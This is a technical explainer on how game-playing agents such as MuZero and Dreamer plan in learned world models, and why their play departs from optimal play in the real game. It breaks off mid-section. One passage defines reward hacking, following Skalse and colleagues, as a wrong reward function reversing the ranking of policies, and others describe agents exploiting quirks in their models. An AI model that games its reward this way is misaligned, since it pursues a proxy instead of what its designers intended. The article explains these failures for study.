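# Planning in a learned world model, and how play departs from the optimum of the real game

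## What does it mean to predict that an agent plays to win the real game?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents learn to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. An agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the outcome. A learning algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. Researchers have long tested agents on games because games have exact rules and undisputed scores.

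Some game-playing agents have learned to choose a move directly from the current position, and some search ahead using rules that a programmer wrote. Others learn a substitute for the rules from experience. This *world model* is a function that predicts what follows an action, and the agents use it to choose or practise their moves. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), searches through its world model before it moves. Dreamer, a family of agents, trains on sequences of play that its world model generates.

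An agent that plans in a learned model chooses the move that looks best in that model, which may not be the best move in the real game. We can therefore predict that it will play the best move under the true rules, or the best move under the rules as it has learned them. These predictions are often the same.

### A river, a ford and a bridge

A small game is enough to define the terms. A token stands on the near bank of a river, and the player has two moves. *Ford* sends the token through the water. With probability one half it reaches the far bank and earns 10 points; otherwise the current carries it away and the game ends with 0 points. *Walk* subtracts 1 point from the score and takes the token upstream to a bridge, where the player can cross for 8 points or give up for 0.

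A *state* describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next (near bank, bridge, game over). An *action* is a move, and the *reward* is the points that come with it. The *transition function*, written T, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In this game, only the ford has an uncertain outcome, with probability one half. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a state onwards, so walking and then crossing has a return of −1 + 8 = 7. Many agents also discount, multiplying a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The river game has no discount unless stated.

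A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each state, and the *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from there, averaged over chance. Value depends on the policy. A player who tosses a coin at the bridge gives the bridge a value of 4, while a player who always crosses gives it a value of 8. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest expected return from every state. Here that means walk, then cross, for 7 points against an average of 5 for fording. (A player who fords and gets lucky scores 10, more than the optimal policy ever scores, and has still chosen the worse move. Results of single games are poor evidence about the quality of play.)

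Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the agent's goal in the same form, as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards under the environment's own probabilities. He adds that these probabilities are usually unknown. A world model is one way for the agent to estimate them.

The best move can depend on the opponent. Suppose one chess move wins if the opponent overlooks a reply and loses otherwise, while a quieter move draws whatever the opponent does. The *minimax* rule rates each move by the worst result that the opponent can force by the end of the game, and picks the move whose worst result is best. With a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1 (the scale that MuZero uses for board games), minimax picks the quiet move, since 0 beats −1. But if this particular opponent overlooks the reply four times in five, the risky move has an expected return of 0.8 − 0.2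 = 0.6, which is better than the draw. We therefore have to specify the opponent to define "playing to win the real game". The usual way is to include the opponent's replies in the transition function. Minimax play is then optimal against a perfect opponent, but may not be against a fallible one.

### Two formulas that differ in one symbol

Let $Q_T(s,a)$ stand for the expected return of playing action $a$ in state $s$ and playing optimally from then on, when T supplies the probabilities:

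$$Q_T(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_T(s',a')\Big]$$

$R$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, and $Q$ is zero once the game is over. The *real-game prediction* gives each move the probability

$$P_{\text{real}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{T}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{T}(s,a')\big)}$$

and the *model-relative prediction* puts the transition function of the agent's world model, $\hat T$, in the place of T:

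$$P_{\text{model}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{\hat T}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{\hat T}(s,a')\big)}$$

The parameter β ≥ 0 controls how random the agent's moves are. All moves are equally likely at β = 0, and probability concentrates on the best move as β grows. Without a parameter like this, a single mistake by the agent would refute either prediction outright, and an observer couldn't tell whether one was closer than the other.

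Suppose that in the agent's world model, the token survives the ford nine times in ten. Fording is then worth 9 under the model but 5 under the true rules, while walking is worth 7 under both. With β = 1, the real-game prediction gives fording a probability of about 0.12, and the model-relative prediction gives it 0.88.

An observer watches ten games and sees nine fords and one walk. At β = 1, the model-relative prediction makes that record roughly nine million times more probable than the real-game prediction does. This ratio overstates the case because the observer doesn't know β and should fit it separately for each prediction. The real-game prediction fits best at β = 0, where play is random, and gives the record a probability of about one in a thousand. The model-relative prediction fits best at β ≈ 1.1 and gives it a probability of about 4 in 100, so the ratio drops to about 40. Because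 noise can account for a good deal of systematic error, a score is informative only if β has been fitted for both predictions.

Both formulas closely resemble those in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, who applied them to people. (Their version also softens the maximum inside $Q$, and the scale of the rewards takes the place of β.) Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The researchers knew the reward and searched for the physics that would make the participants' actions most probable. The inferred physics ran slower than the real game, which fits how the participants visibly played. They acted as though gravity were weaker than it is, and they crashed a lot. The inferred physics explained their actions better than the true physics did.

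Reddy and colleagues then used the recovered physics to translate each command into the thruster action that in the real game would produce the movement the participant seemed to expect. Participants landed more often and crashed less. This partly supports the recovered model, but the translation also slowed the craft by 30 per cent on average, and a slower craft is presumably easier to land whatever its pilot assumes about gravity.

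The model-relative prediction is weaker if the observer chooses $\hat T$ after seeing the play, because some choice of $\hat T$ will fit almost any play. In the river example, $\hat T$ was fixed beforehand. Reddy and colleagues point out that, for a single task, a model in which every action leads straight to the best possible state can explain the play. Their participants faced nine different landing sites, which narrows the choice of $\hat T$.

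### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), the standard philosophical treatment of predicting a machine by ascribing a goal to it, starts from a chess computer and distinguishes three ways to predict its next move. One can trace the electrical state of the hardware (the physical stance), follow the program (the design stance), or assume that the machine is rational, credit it with goals and information, and work out what it would be reasonable to do (the *intentional stance*). Dennett held that the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict in practice from the first two stances. His account allows both predictions above. He first describes the opponent as looking for the most rational move "given the rules and goals of chess", which is the real-game prediction. He then makes rationality relative to the machine's information,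 including any misinformation. If that misinformation is a faulty world model, the result is the model-relative prediction.

Dennett also lists ways such forecasts can fail even when the machine is perfectly rational. Several moves may be equally good given the machine's goals and information. This is common in won chess positions, where a dozen moves may all keep the win and both formulas give them equal probability. The observer may also be worse than the machine at finding the best move, which is a serious problem for the real-game prediction because nobody can compute $Q_T$ exactly for chess or Go.

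### Four ways to miss the best move

An agent that clearly plays the game well enough can still depart from optimal play for any of four reasons. Each is enough on its own to make an agent ford the river.

- Another goal. The agent maximises something other than the score by which the observer judges it. With a discount factor of 0.5, the 8 points at the bridge shrink to 4 as seen from the near bank, so walking comes to 3 and fording to 5. For that goal, fording is correct.
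- A wrong world model. The agent's model puts the chance of surviving the ford at 0.9, as above, and fording looks worth 9.
- Wrong value estimates. Agents seldom follow every line of play to its end. They stop somewhere and consult a learned estimate of how good the position is. If that estimate rates the bridge at 4 when its true value is 8, walking again comes to 3.
- Too little search. An agent that looks one move ahead and counts only the points it meets on the way compares an average of 5 with −1.

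All four agents ford every time from the near bank, so even a thousand games from there would not tell them apart. We would have to test them from other positions or under altered rules.

It takes some care to distinguish a wrong model from wrong values, because an agent often computes its values with its model. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the value functions in the methods it covers relative to the learned model, and treats them all as estimates because the true ones are unavailable. An agent can therefore misjudge a position even relative to its own model. When it does, the model-relative prediction also fails, because it corrects only for errors in the model.

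An agent's goal can also be hard to separate from its world model. MuZero, for example, learns to predict rewards as part of its model. If it predicts 10 points where the game gives 2, the error is in the model, and the goal is still to collect as many of the game's points as possible.

An agent that has the exact rules of a game cannot have a wrong world model, but it can still have the other three faults. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor at DeepMind, is such an agent, because its programmers supplied the rules of Go, chess and shogi. Exact rules don't make a game solvable; backgammon, for example, has around 10²⁰ positions, far too many to work through one by one. A strong backgammon program may well misjudge a large share of them without its results suffering, if those positions never come up against good players.

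If an agent has the exact rules, bad values and short search do harm only in combination. With perfect value estimates, a single move of lookahead would be enough (if the agent rates the bridge at 8, it prefers walking to fording), and with a search to the end of every line, it wouldn't need value estimates. Neither remedy corrects a wrong model. Longer search and better values bring the agent closer to the best play in its model, so it keeps fording, with more confidence.

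In people, limited computation can be mistaken for a wrong model. Reddy and colleagues concede that their participants might have known the real physics but planned with a simpler version because using the full one was too much work.

### Evidence from outside and from inside

Two kinds of evidence can help identify the cause. *Black-box evidence* is whatever an observer can learn from the agent's moves and results, including in games set up to test it, such as one where the river has a calmer ford or the bridge has a higher reward. *Internal evidence* comes from inside the agent: the rewards and values its network predicts, the lines its search examined, and the numbers inside the network.

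Often only the black-box kind of prediction is available, for example to an opponent, or to an outside tester whom a company allows to play against its agent but not to copy it. Dennett similarly assigned the intentional stance to a machine's opponent and the design stance to whoever has to redesign it. Human and animal players have no readable network. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu and Schrater (2018) assume that such a player acts rationally on its own, possibly mistaken, understanding of the task. They then look for the understanding and the reward that make its observed actions most probable. They recovered both correctly for simulated foragers, whose true understanding and reward were known.

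A reader with full access to MuZero's network could see that it overrates fording but would still have to work out why. If a program stored the river game as a table, the reader could find 0.9 in the entry for the ford, but MuZero has no such entry. It turns the position into a list of numbers, its hidden state. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained that state only to yield good predictions of rewards, values and moves, and did not require it to match the true state of the game.

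## How do MuZero and Dreamer turn a learned model into moves?

MuZero searches ahead in its world model before each move, while Dreamer trains a policy in its model and then plays without looking ahead. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls MuZero's method *decision-time planning*, and Murphy calls Dreamer's *background planning*. A model error can spoil a move in either agent, through the search in MuZero and through the trained policy in Dreamer.

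### MuZero's three functions

MuZero's world model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks that learn together:

- The *representation function* h turns recent observations into a hidden state, $s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$. In Atari video games it takes in the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. In Go it takes in the last 8 board positions and in chess the last 100, because some draws depend on the history (for example, fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move).
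- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: $(r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k)$. The superscript k counts steps inside the model.
- The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and estimates how good it is and which actions are promising: $(p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$. Here v is a value and p is the *policy prior*, a first guess at the probability of each action.

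The agent can follow any line of play without acting in the real game by applying h once and then g repeatedly. In Pong, it could encode the recent screen images, feed in the paddle moves "up, up, stay", and read off a predicted reward after each one, all without generating an image of the game. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports experiments with a version of MuZero that also had to reproduce its observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour stayed much the same.

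For each hidden state and action, g produces exactly one next state. Such a model has no dice in it, but it can still price a gamble. In the river game it could learn to predict a reward of 5 for fording, the average of 10 and 0, and would then correctly prefer to walk. Difficulties start when the best next action depends on how the gamble turned out, because the tree holds only one continuation and the search can't plan a separate reply for each outcome. Stochastic MuZero, a later extension, splits each step in two. One function predicts the situation just after the player's move, and another predicts what follows once chance has acted. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes this version, which needs five functions. (2048 is a puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after every move.)

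### The tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* grows a tree of possible continuations. The root is the hidden state of the current position, each branch is an action, and the nodes further out are hidden states that g has predicted. The search repeats one routine, the *simulation*, a fixed number of times. This number is the *search budget*, and Schrittwieser and colleagues set it to 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation has three stages:

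1. Selection. From the root, the search follows the highest-scoring action at each node until it comes to one that it hasn't yet tried there.
2. Expansion. The dynamics function predicts the reward and next hidden state for that action, the prediction function supplies a value and a policy prior, and the tree gains a node.
3. Backup. The search adds the predicted rewards along the path to the predicted value at its end, with discounting, and uses the sum to update the average return of every action on the path. It also raises their visit counts by one.

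The score in the selection stage is

$$\bar Q(s,a)+P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to action a at that node, $P(s,a)$ is its policy prior, and $\bar Q(s,a)$ is its average return so far. The bar means that the search has rescaled the returns to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest in the tree, so that one formula works for games with very different scores. With the published constants ($c_1=1.25$ and $c_2=19652$), the last bracket hardly changes. It starts at 1.25 and reaches only 1.29 after 800 visits.

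The average return draws the search towards actions that have done well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits. At a node with 100 visits, an untried action with a prior of 0.1 has a bonus of about 1.25, which is enough to get it tried even if another action has a perfect average. With a prior of 0.001, the bonus is about 0.013, and the search won't try the action unless every other action has an average close to zero. The policy prior therefore determines which parts of the model the search uses. Large model errors in lines that the prior rules out do no harm, but the search also misses any brilliant moves in those lines.

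Older forms of tree search estimated the value of a new node by playing random moves to the end of the game. MuZero uses its learned value instead (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023). Every reward, value and prior in the tree therefore comes from a network, and the real game supplies only the observations at the root.

When the budget runs out, the agent chooses by visit counts:

$$p(a)=\frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

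Visit counts are a steadier guide than average returns, since an action with a single lucky simulation can have a high average. The temperature T sets how random the choice is. In its Atari training games, MuZero used T = 1 for the first half of training, then 0.5, then 0.25. If one action has 46 visits and the only other action has 4, the agent plays the less visited one 8 per cent of the time at T = 1, but only about once in 17,500 times at T = 0.25. An odd move in a record of training games may therefore come from this sampling rather than a misjudgement. T works like β in the formulas for the two predictions, except that it applies to visit counts instead of expected returns.

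### What MuZero's training corrects

MuZero learns from games that it has played with this search. Training picks a position from a stored game, encodes it with h, and applies g five times, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. It then compares the model's outputs with what happened:

$$L=c\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\sum_{k=0}^{5}\big(E_k^{\text{policy}}+E_k^{\text{value}}+E_k^{\text{reward}}\big)$$

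Each $E_k$ measures the mismatch between a target and the prediction made k steps into the model, and the first term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The reward target is the reward the game gave. The policy target is the share of visits each action received in the search at that point. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them.

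Board games give no reward until the end, so Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward term for them. They trained the chess model to predict only who will win and what the search will recommend, not positions, captures or checks.

MuZero's model learns from rewards and final results in the real game, but its policy targets come from searches inside the model. If a model error repeatedly misleads the search, training copies the bad preference into the policy prior, which then steers later searches. That preference can affect play even with a single simulation, when MuZero simply follows its prior.

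The loss also has two large gaps. It tests the model only along the actions that the agent took, although much of the search explores others. It tests only five steps, although a search can go deeper. In both cases, the search relies on the network to generalise from the lines of play covered in training.

### Illegal moves and finished games

AlphaZero's search is nearly the same as MuZero's, and its network also supplies a policy prior and a value. However, AlphaZero moves through the tree with a simulator that applies the exact rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues list three jobs that this simulator does. In MuZero, the network does nearly all of this work.

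| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Position after a move | Simulator | Dynamics function |
| Legal moves at the root | Simulator | Real game |
| Legal moves deeper in the tree | Simulator | No check; the policy prior should be low for illegal moves |
| End of the game | Search stops and uses the true result | Search can continue; the network supplies the value |

MuZero never plays an illegal move, because the search considers only legal moves at the root. Deeper in the tree, it can consider any move the network can express, which in chess includes moves that land off the board. Illegal moves get no visits at the root, so their policy targets are zero, and the network soon learns to give them very little probability. This makes the search less likely to try them deeper in the tree. But no stored game contains an illegal move, so the dynamics function is never trained to predict what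 follows one. If the search tries one anyway, the predicted consequences could be anything.

Suppose that an opponent's knight is pinned to its king, so that the rules forbid it to move. MuZero considers an attack, and two moves into the tree, the knight captures the attacking piece. The search lowers its estimate of the attack and may choose something quieter. An observer would see a legal, slightly timid move, with nothing to show that an illegal defence was behind it. (I know of no report of this particular mistake; the design merely permits it.)

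The search can also continue past checkmate. To make this harmless, training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should predict the same value whatever moves follow. In the river game, the search could move the token to the bridge after the current has carried the token away. A well-trained network would still predict 0, but a poorly trained one could predict 8 points even though the game had already ended.

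### Dreamer's world model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. The agent has a world model, an *actor* (its policy) and a *critic* (which estimates values). All three learn while the agent plays.

The world model is recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from each step to the next:

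$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)$$

The memory is $h_t$, the screen image is $x_t$, and $z_t$ is a compact code for what the image shows. (This h is unrelated to MuZero's representation function.) During real play, q computes the code from the image. An imagined rollout has no image, so p predicts the code from the memory. The symbol ∼ means the model draws the code at random, so the same action can lead to different futures. Fording could succeed in half of the rollouts and fail in the rest, which MuZero's deterministic model cannot represent.

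Other parts of the model use the memory and the code to predict the reward, whether the game continues, and the image. Training on stored play improves these predictions and brings the codes that p predicts closer to the codes that q computes from real images. Unlike MuZero, Dreamer explicitly predicts whether the game is over.

When Hafner and colleagues blocked Dreamer's different learning signals in turn, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstructing the image and less on predicting rewards and values. MuZero's loss has no image term, so a detail affects it only if it helps predict rewards, values or moves. A small ball covers only a few pixels, so it could have very little effect on Dreamer's loss but a large effect on MuZero's.

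### Practice in imagination

To train the actor, Dreamer takes situations from stored real play and continues each one inside the world model. The actor picks an action, the model predicts what follows, and the actor picks again, for 15 steps. (The paper gives this number as 16 in one place, presumably because it counts the starting state there.) In Atari, the agent repeats each action for four frames, so 15 steps cover 60 frames, or about one second of play.

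Few plans pay off within a second, so the critic has to estimate the rest. Dreamer combines its estimates with the predicted rewards:

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_t+\lambda R_{t+1}\big],\qquad R_T=v_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, and $c_t$ is 1 if the game continues and 0 if it is over. The constant λ = 0.95 sets the relative weight of the rollout and the critic. Training makes an action more likely if $R_t$ is higher than the critic's estimate and less likely if it is lower. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor from settling on particular actions too early.

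Dreamer's critic learns to predict $R_t$, mainly on imagined rollouts. A second loss term, weighted 0.3 compared with 1 for the imagined rollouts, trains it on stored play with the game's real rewards. MuZero trains its value estimates on real results in board games and on ten real rewards at a time in Atari, so an imagined reward can inflate Dreamer's values more directly than MuZero's.

Both agents use a discount factor of 0.997 in Atari, so a point earned 333 steps (about 22 seconds) from now counts for 37 per cent as much as a point earned now. Even with a perfect model, either agent could therefore give up a larger final score to get points earlier. This fault is listed among the causes above as "another goal".

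In the real game, Dreamer updates its memory, encodes the latest image, and draws an action from the actor. Hafner and colleagues state that it does this without lookahead planning, so it has no search budget to adjust.

### Dreamer 4

DreamerV3 keeps returning to the real game, which can expose plans that work only in imagination. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Dreamer 4 never acted in the game until its evaluation, so it had no such check during training.

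Its world model is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and training has three phases. The model first learns to predict video from past images and actions. It then learns to predict rewards and to imitate the recorded players' actions. In the last phase, reinforcement learning improves the imitating policy on imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations. The transformer stays frozen during that phase, so any errors it still has go uncorrected.

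Three design choices limit the damage. A penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the imitating policy discourages the policy from exploiting quirks of the model with behaviour that no recorded player showed. Training also hides the current task from the part of the network that predicts the future. Otherwise the model might predict that a tree will fall because the task is to fell trees, whatever the agent does. Finally, the policy and reward training emphasises recordings of successful play, but the video prediction learns from an even sample to avoid what the paper calls "optimistic generations".

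Dreamer 4's policy update may work in the opposite direction, because it depends only on whether a rollout went better or worse than the critic expected, not by how much. This keeps tasks with large rewards from crowding out the others, but a tiny imagined advantage then pushes the policy as hard as a large one. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that their model is far from a full copy of Minecraft. Its memory lasts only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause.

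### One mistake in both agents

Such errors also occur in much simpler games. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained DreamerV3 and four other agents on Pong, froze their world models, and let an outside policy play in them. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model, and in that of another agent, TWISTER, the ball and paddle interacted in ways the game doesn't allow. The generated images looked consistent when the agents' own policies played, so someone who inspected only an agent's usual play could easily miss these errors.

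Suppose a learned model predicts that a steep shot will pass through the opponent's paddle and score a point. In the real game, the opponent returns that shot, and the agent would do better to play a flat one.

In MuZero, the mistake would appear as a predicted reward, or a high value, a few steps after the steep shot. In an invented example of how the search handles this mistake, the policy prior is 0.8 for the flat shot and 0.2 for the steep one, and returns in the tree range from 0 to 1. Every simulation of the flat shot returns 0.5. The first ten simulations of the steep shot stop before the ball reaches the paddle and return a realistic 0.3, but all later ones reach the imagined point and return 1.

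With a budget of 50 simulations, MuZero's selection formula gives the flat shot 46 visits and the steep shot 4. The agent plays the flat shot, and the error has no effect because the search hasn't reached it. The steep shot gets its eleventh simulation only after more than 150 in total. From then on, it receives every simulation, and it overtakes the flat shot at a budget of just over 290. With 400 simulations, the steep shot leads by 254 visits to 146, so the longer search makes the agent play the worse shot.

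A longer search can also correct a mistake that a short one makes. This happens if the value network overrates the steep shot but the dynamics function correctly predicts the bounce. So a move that changes with the search budget doesn't prove that the model is faulty. AlphaZero also changes its choice of move with more search, even though it uses the exact rules of the game.

In Dreamer, the same mistake affects the actor during training, before the match. Suppose that the imagined point arrives five steps after the steep shot, and that the critic predicts 0 throughout. The formula for $R_t$ then gives the steep shot a return of $(0.997\times0.95)^5\approx0.76$ and the flat shot a return of 0, so training raises the probability of the steep shot. As the critic learns to predict the point, its estimate rises above the flat shot's return, and training lowers the flat shot's probability. After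 many such rollouts, the actor plays the steep shot almost every time. More computation time during the match would not help, because the agent has no procedure that could use it.

Further training might help, because once DreamerV3 plays the shot in the real game, the opponent's returns enter its stored experience and the world model can learn the bounce from them. The model then stops predicting a point for the shot, and training can move the actor away from it. Lu and colleagues suggest that this constant refitting partly explains how agents can play well with poor models, since the model needs to be right only near the policy's current play. If training stops too early, or if the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, as Dreamer 4 does, the steep shot stays in the policy.

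Dreamer still uses part of its world model during play. The actor's only inputs are the memory and the code, both computed by the world model. If the encoder fails to capture the ball, the actor has to choose a move without the ball's position, however well it was trained. So although Dreamer's prediction errors affect play through training, its perception errors can spoil the current move. Perception errors can do the same in MuZero, because its search starts from the representation function's encoding of the screen.

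## When does an error in the model change which play looks best?

An error in a world model affects play only if it reverses the order of two options. For example, in a game with one decision, the agent can take a safe exit for a reward of 0.6, or a shortcut of n steps that gives a reward of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 in the real game, but 0.97 in the agent's model. Without discounting, the shortcut's expected reward is $0.9^n$ in the real game and $0.97^n$ in the model.

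| Steps | Real value of the shortcut | Value in the model | Best in the real game | Best in the model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.885 | Shortcut | Shortcut | 0 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.859 | Exit | Shortcut | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.737 | Exit | Shortcut | 0.251 |
| 16 | 0.185 | 0.614 | Exit | Shortcut | 0.415 |
| 17 | 0.167 | 0.596 | Exit | Exit | 0 |

Up to 4 steps, the shortcut is the better choice in both the model and the real game. From 5 to 16 steps, it is better only in the model, so an agent that plays the best move in its model takes the shortcut when it should take the exit. From 17 steps, the exit is better in both.

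The size of an error is a poor guide to how much it harms play. The model overestimates the shortcut most at 17 steps, by 0.429, but this doesn't change which play looks best, because even the inflated value is below the 0.6 the shortcut would need to exceed. The river game has a similar margin. Walking is worth 7 and fording is worth 10 times the chance of survival, so walking still looks better as long as the model puts that chance below 0.7. The true chance is 0.5.

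A model can also underrate the shortcut. If it gives each step a 0.8 chance of success, the agent avoids the shortcut when it has 3 or 4 steps, even though taking it is better. The loss is at most 0.129, but this error may last longer than the opposite one. An agent that overrates the shortcut takes it, fails more often than predicted, and can correct its model, whereas an agent that avoids the shortcut never collects the evidence it would need to do so.

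### Model exploitation

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this kind of reversal into a definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π from the start of the game under the true transition function T, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ its expected return under the model's. The two transition functions are *exploitable*, for given rewards and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

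$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi')>J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

With a ten-step shortcut, π is the policy of leaving and π′ is the policy of taking the shortcut. The definition compares two rankings of the same policies, so it applies whether or not an agent acts on either ranking.

The paper's main theorem is that every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of transition functions is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set. A transition function is *trivial* if all policies have the same expected return under it. Two transition functions are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order. A policy set contains an *open set* if it includes some policy that gives every move a positive probability, and all policies whose move probabilities are close to that policy's. The set of all policies, including randomised ones, contains an open set, but a finite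 list of policies does not.

The proof uses small changes to a policy's move probabilities. In both the real game and the model, some direction of change raises the expected return fastest. If the two directions differ, some change raises the return in the real game but lowers it in the model. A small step forwards and a small step back along that change then give two policies whose order in the real game is reversed in the model. If the directions agree throughout some region, however small, they agree everywhere, because the expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in the move probabilities. The ranking of policies is then the same in the game and the model.

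In the four-step shortcut example, the game and the model are an equivalent pair, because only the probability of taking the shortcut matters and raising it raises the return in both. If the player can also give up for a return of 0, the three moves still have the same order in both (shortcut, exit, give up), but the order of some policies reverses when the player can randomise. Always exiting is worth 0.6 in both, while taking the shortcut 80 per cent of the time and giving up otherwise is worth 0.525 in the real game and 0.708 in the model.

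An agent that maximises its return in the model plays neither of these policies. It always takes the shortcut, which is correct. So the theorem shows that the set contains a reversal, but an agent may never encounter it.

The theorem also applies to the set of policies whose return is within any margin of the best, however small, so the model can misrank near-optimal policies as well as absurd ones. But an agent that chooses the worse of two policies in this set loses at most the margin, so these misrankings can be harmless too.

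*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives no general answer for finite lists of policies. In one example, the first policy collects a reward at every step, the second never does, and the third collects it in only one of two states. These policies rank in the same order under every transition function, so no error in the model can change their order. The proofs also assume a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe.

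The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for *reward hacking*, where the reward function is wrong instead of the transition function. If a wrong transition function reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function also reverses it under the true rules. For example, an agent with the exact rules would also take the ten-step shortcut if its reward function gave 2 for completing it, since 2 × 0.349 is more than 0.6. But a wrong reward function can reverse some rankings that no wrong transition function can. If each action earns the same reward in every state, and the policies' moves don't depend on the state, an error in the transition function can't change how the policies rank.

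### The simulation lemma

To limit the damage from a wrong model, we need to know how far it can misjudge a single policy. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives a limit. Let δ be the largest amount of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. In the shortcut game δ is 0.07, because the model moves 0.07 of probability from failure to success. Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts rewards correctly. In its original form, the lemma then limits the error in any policy's value to

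$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for γ = 0.9, is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps whose rewards matter. The limit grows with the square of the horizon because a longer game gives the model more steps at which to make an error, and each error can affect more later rewards.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this limit is often far too high. With γ = 0.9, no policy can return more than 10, but for δ = 0.14 the original lemma allows an error of 12.6. This happens because the lemma adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total passes 1, which no probability can exceed. With δ = 0.07, the total passes 1 after fifteen steps.

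Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability that the game and the model still put on the same states. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after fifteen steps it is at least $0.93^{15}$, or 0.34. Writing h for the effective horizon, their limit for a model with correct rewards is

$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

For δ = 0.14 and h = 10, this is 5.58. They also construct a game in which the error is exactly B, so no limit smaller than B can hold for all games.

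An error in the model's values reduces the agent's real return only if it changes which policy looks best. If the model misjudges the value of each policy by at most B, the best policy may look B worse than it is and the chosen policy B better, so the agent loses at most 2B by playing the policy that looks best. In the ten-step shortcut example, the model overestimates the value of the shortcut by 0.389 and values the exit correctly. The shortcut looks 0.137 better than the exit but is actually 0.251 worse, and these two numbers add up to the error, apart from rounding.

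### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses Lobel and Parr's limit to find out when larger reversals are impossible. It sets a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if π beats π′ by more than ε in the real game and π′ beats π by more than ε in the model. The model's errors about the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so no such reversal exists if B is at most ε. Solving for the horizon gives the *safe horizon*

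$$H=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}+\Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2}$$

No reversal exceeds the tolerance as long as the effective horizon is at most H. With ε = 1, H is $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$. The safe horizon is then 11 steps at δ = 0.01 and 101 steps at δ = 0.0001, so a model must be a hundred times more accurate to make the safe horizon about ten times as long. To guarantee this for the 333-step horizon that MuZero and Dreamer use in Atari, δ would have to be about 0.000009.

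This is a worst-case guarantee, and the game that attains it is unusual because the model's errors, though tiny, all favour the worse action. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a second state gives no reward and has no way out. In the first state, action A always keeps the player there, while action B leads to the second state with probability δ. The model swaps the effects of A and B. At δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11 steps, always playing A returns 11 in the real game and always playing B returns about 10, but the model reverses these values.

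Most errors don't line up like this. The paper compares the guarantee with the reversals that occur in a three-state game with γ = 0.9, among policies that use the same move probabilities in every state. For one model with δ = 0.14, the guarantee rules out only reversals larger than 5.58, but none of any size occur. Of two other models, the less accurate one (δ = 0.81) had a largest reversal of 0.66, compared with 4.35 for the more accurate one (δ = 0.64).

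A long game beyond the safe horizon can therefore still be free of reversals. There are other reasons not to read much into the number:

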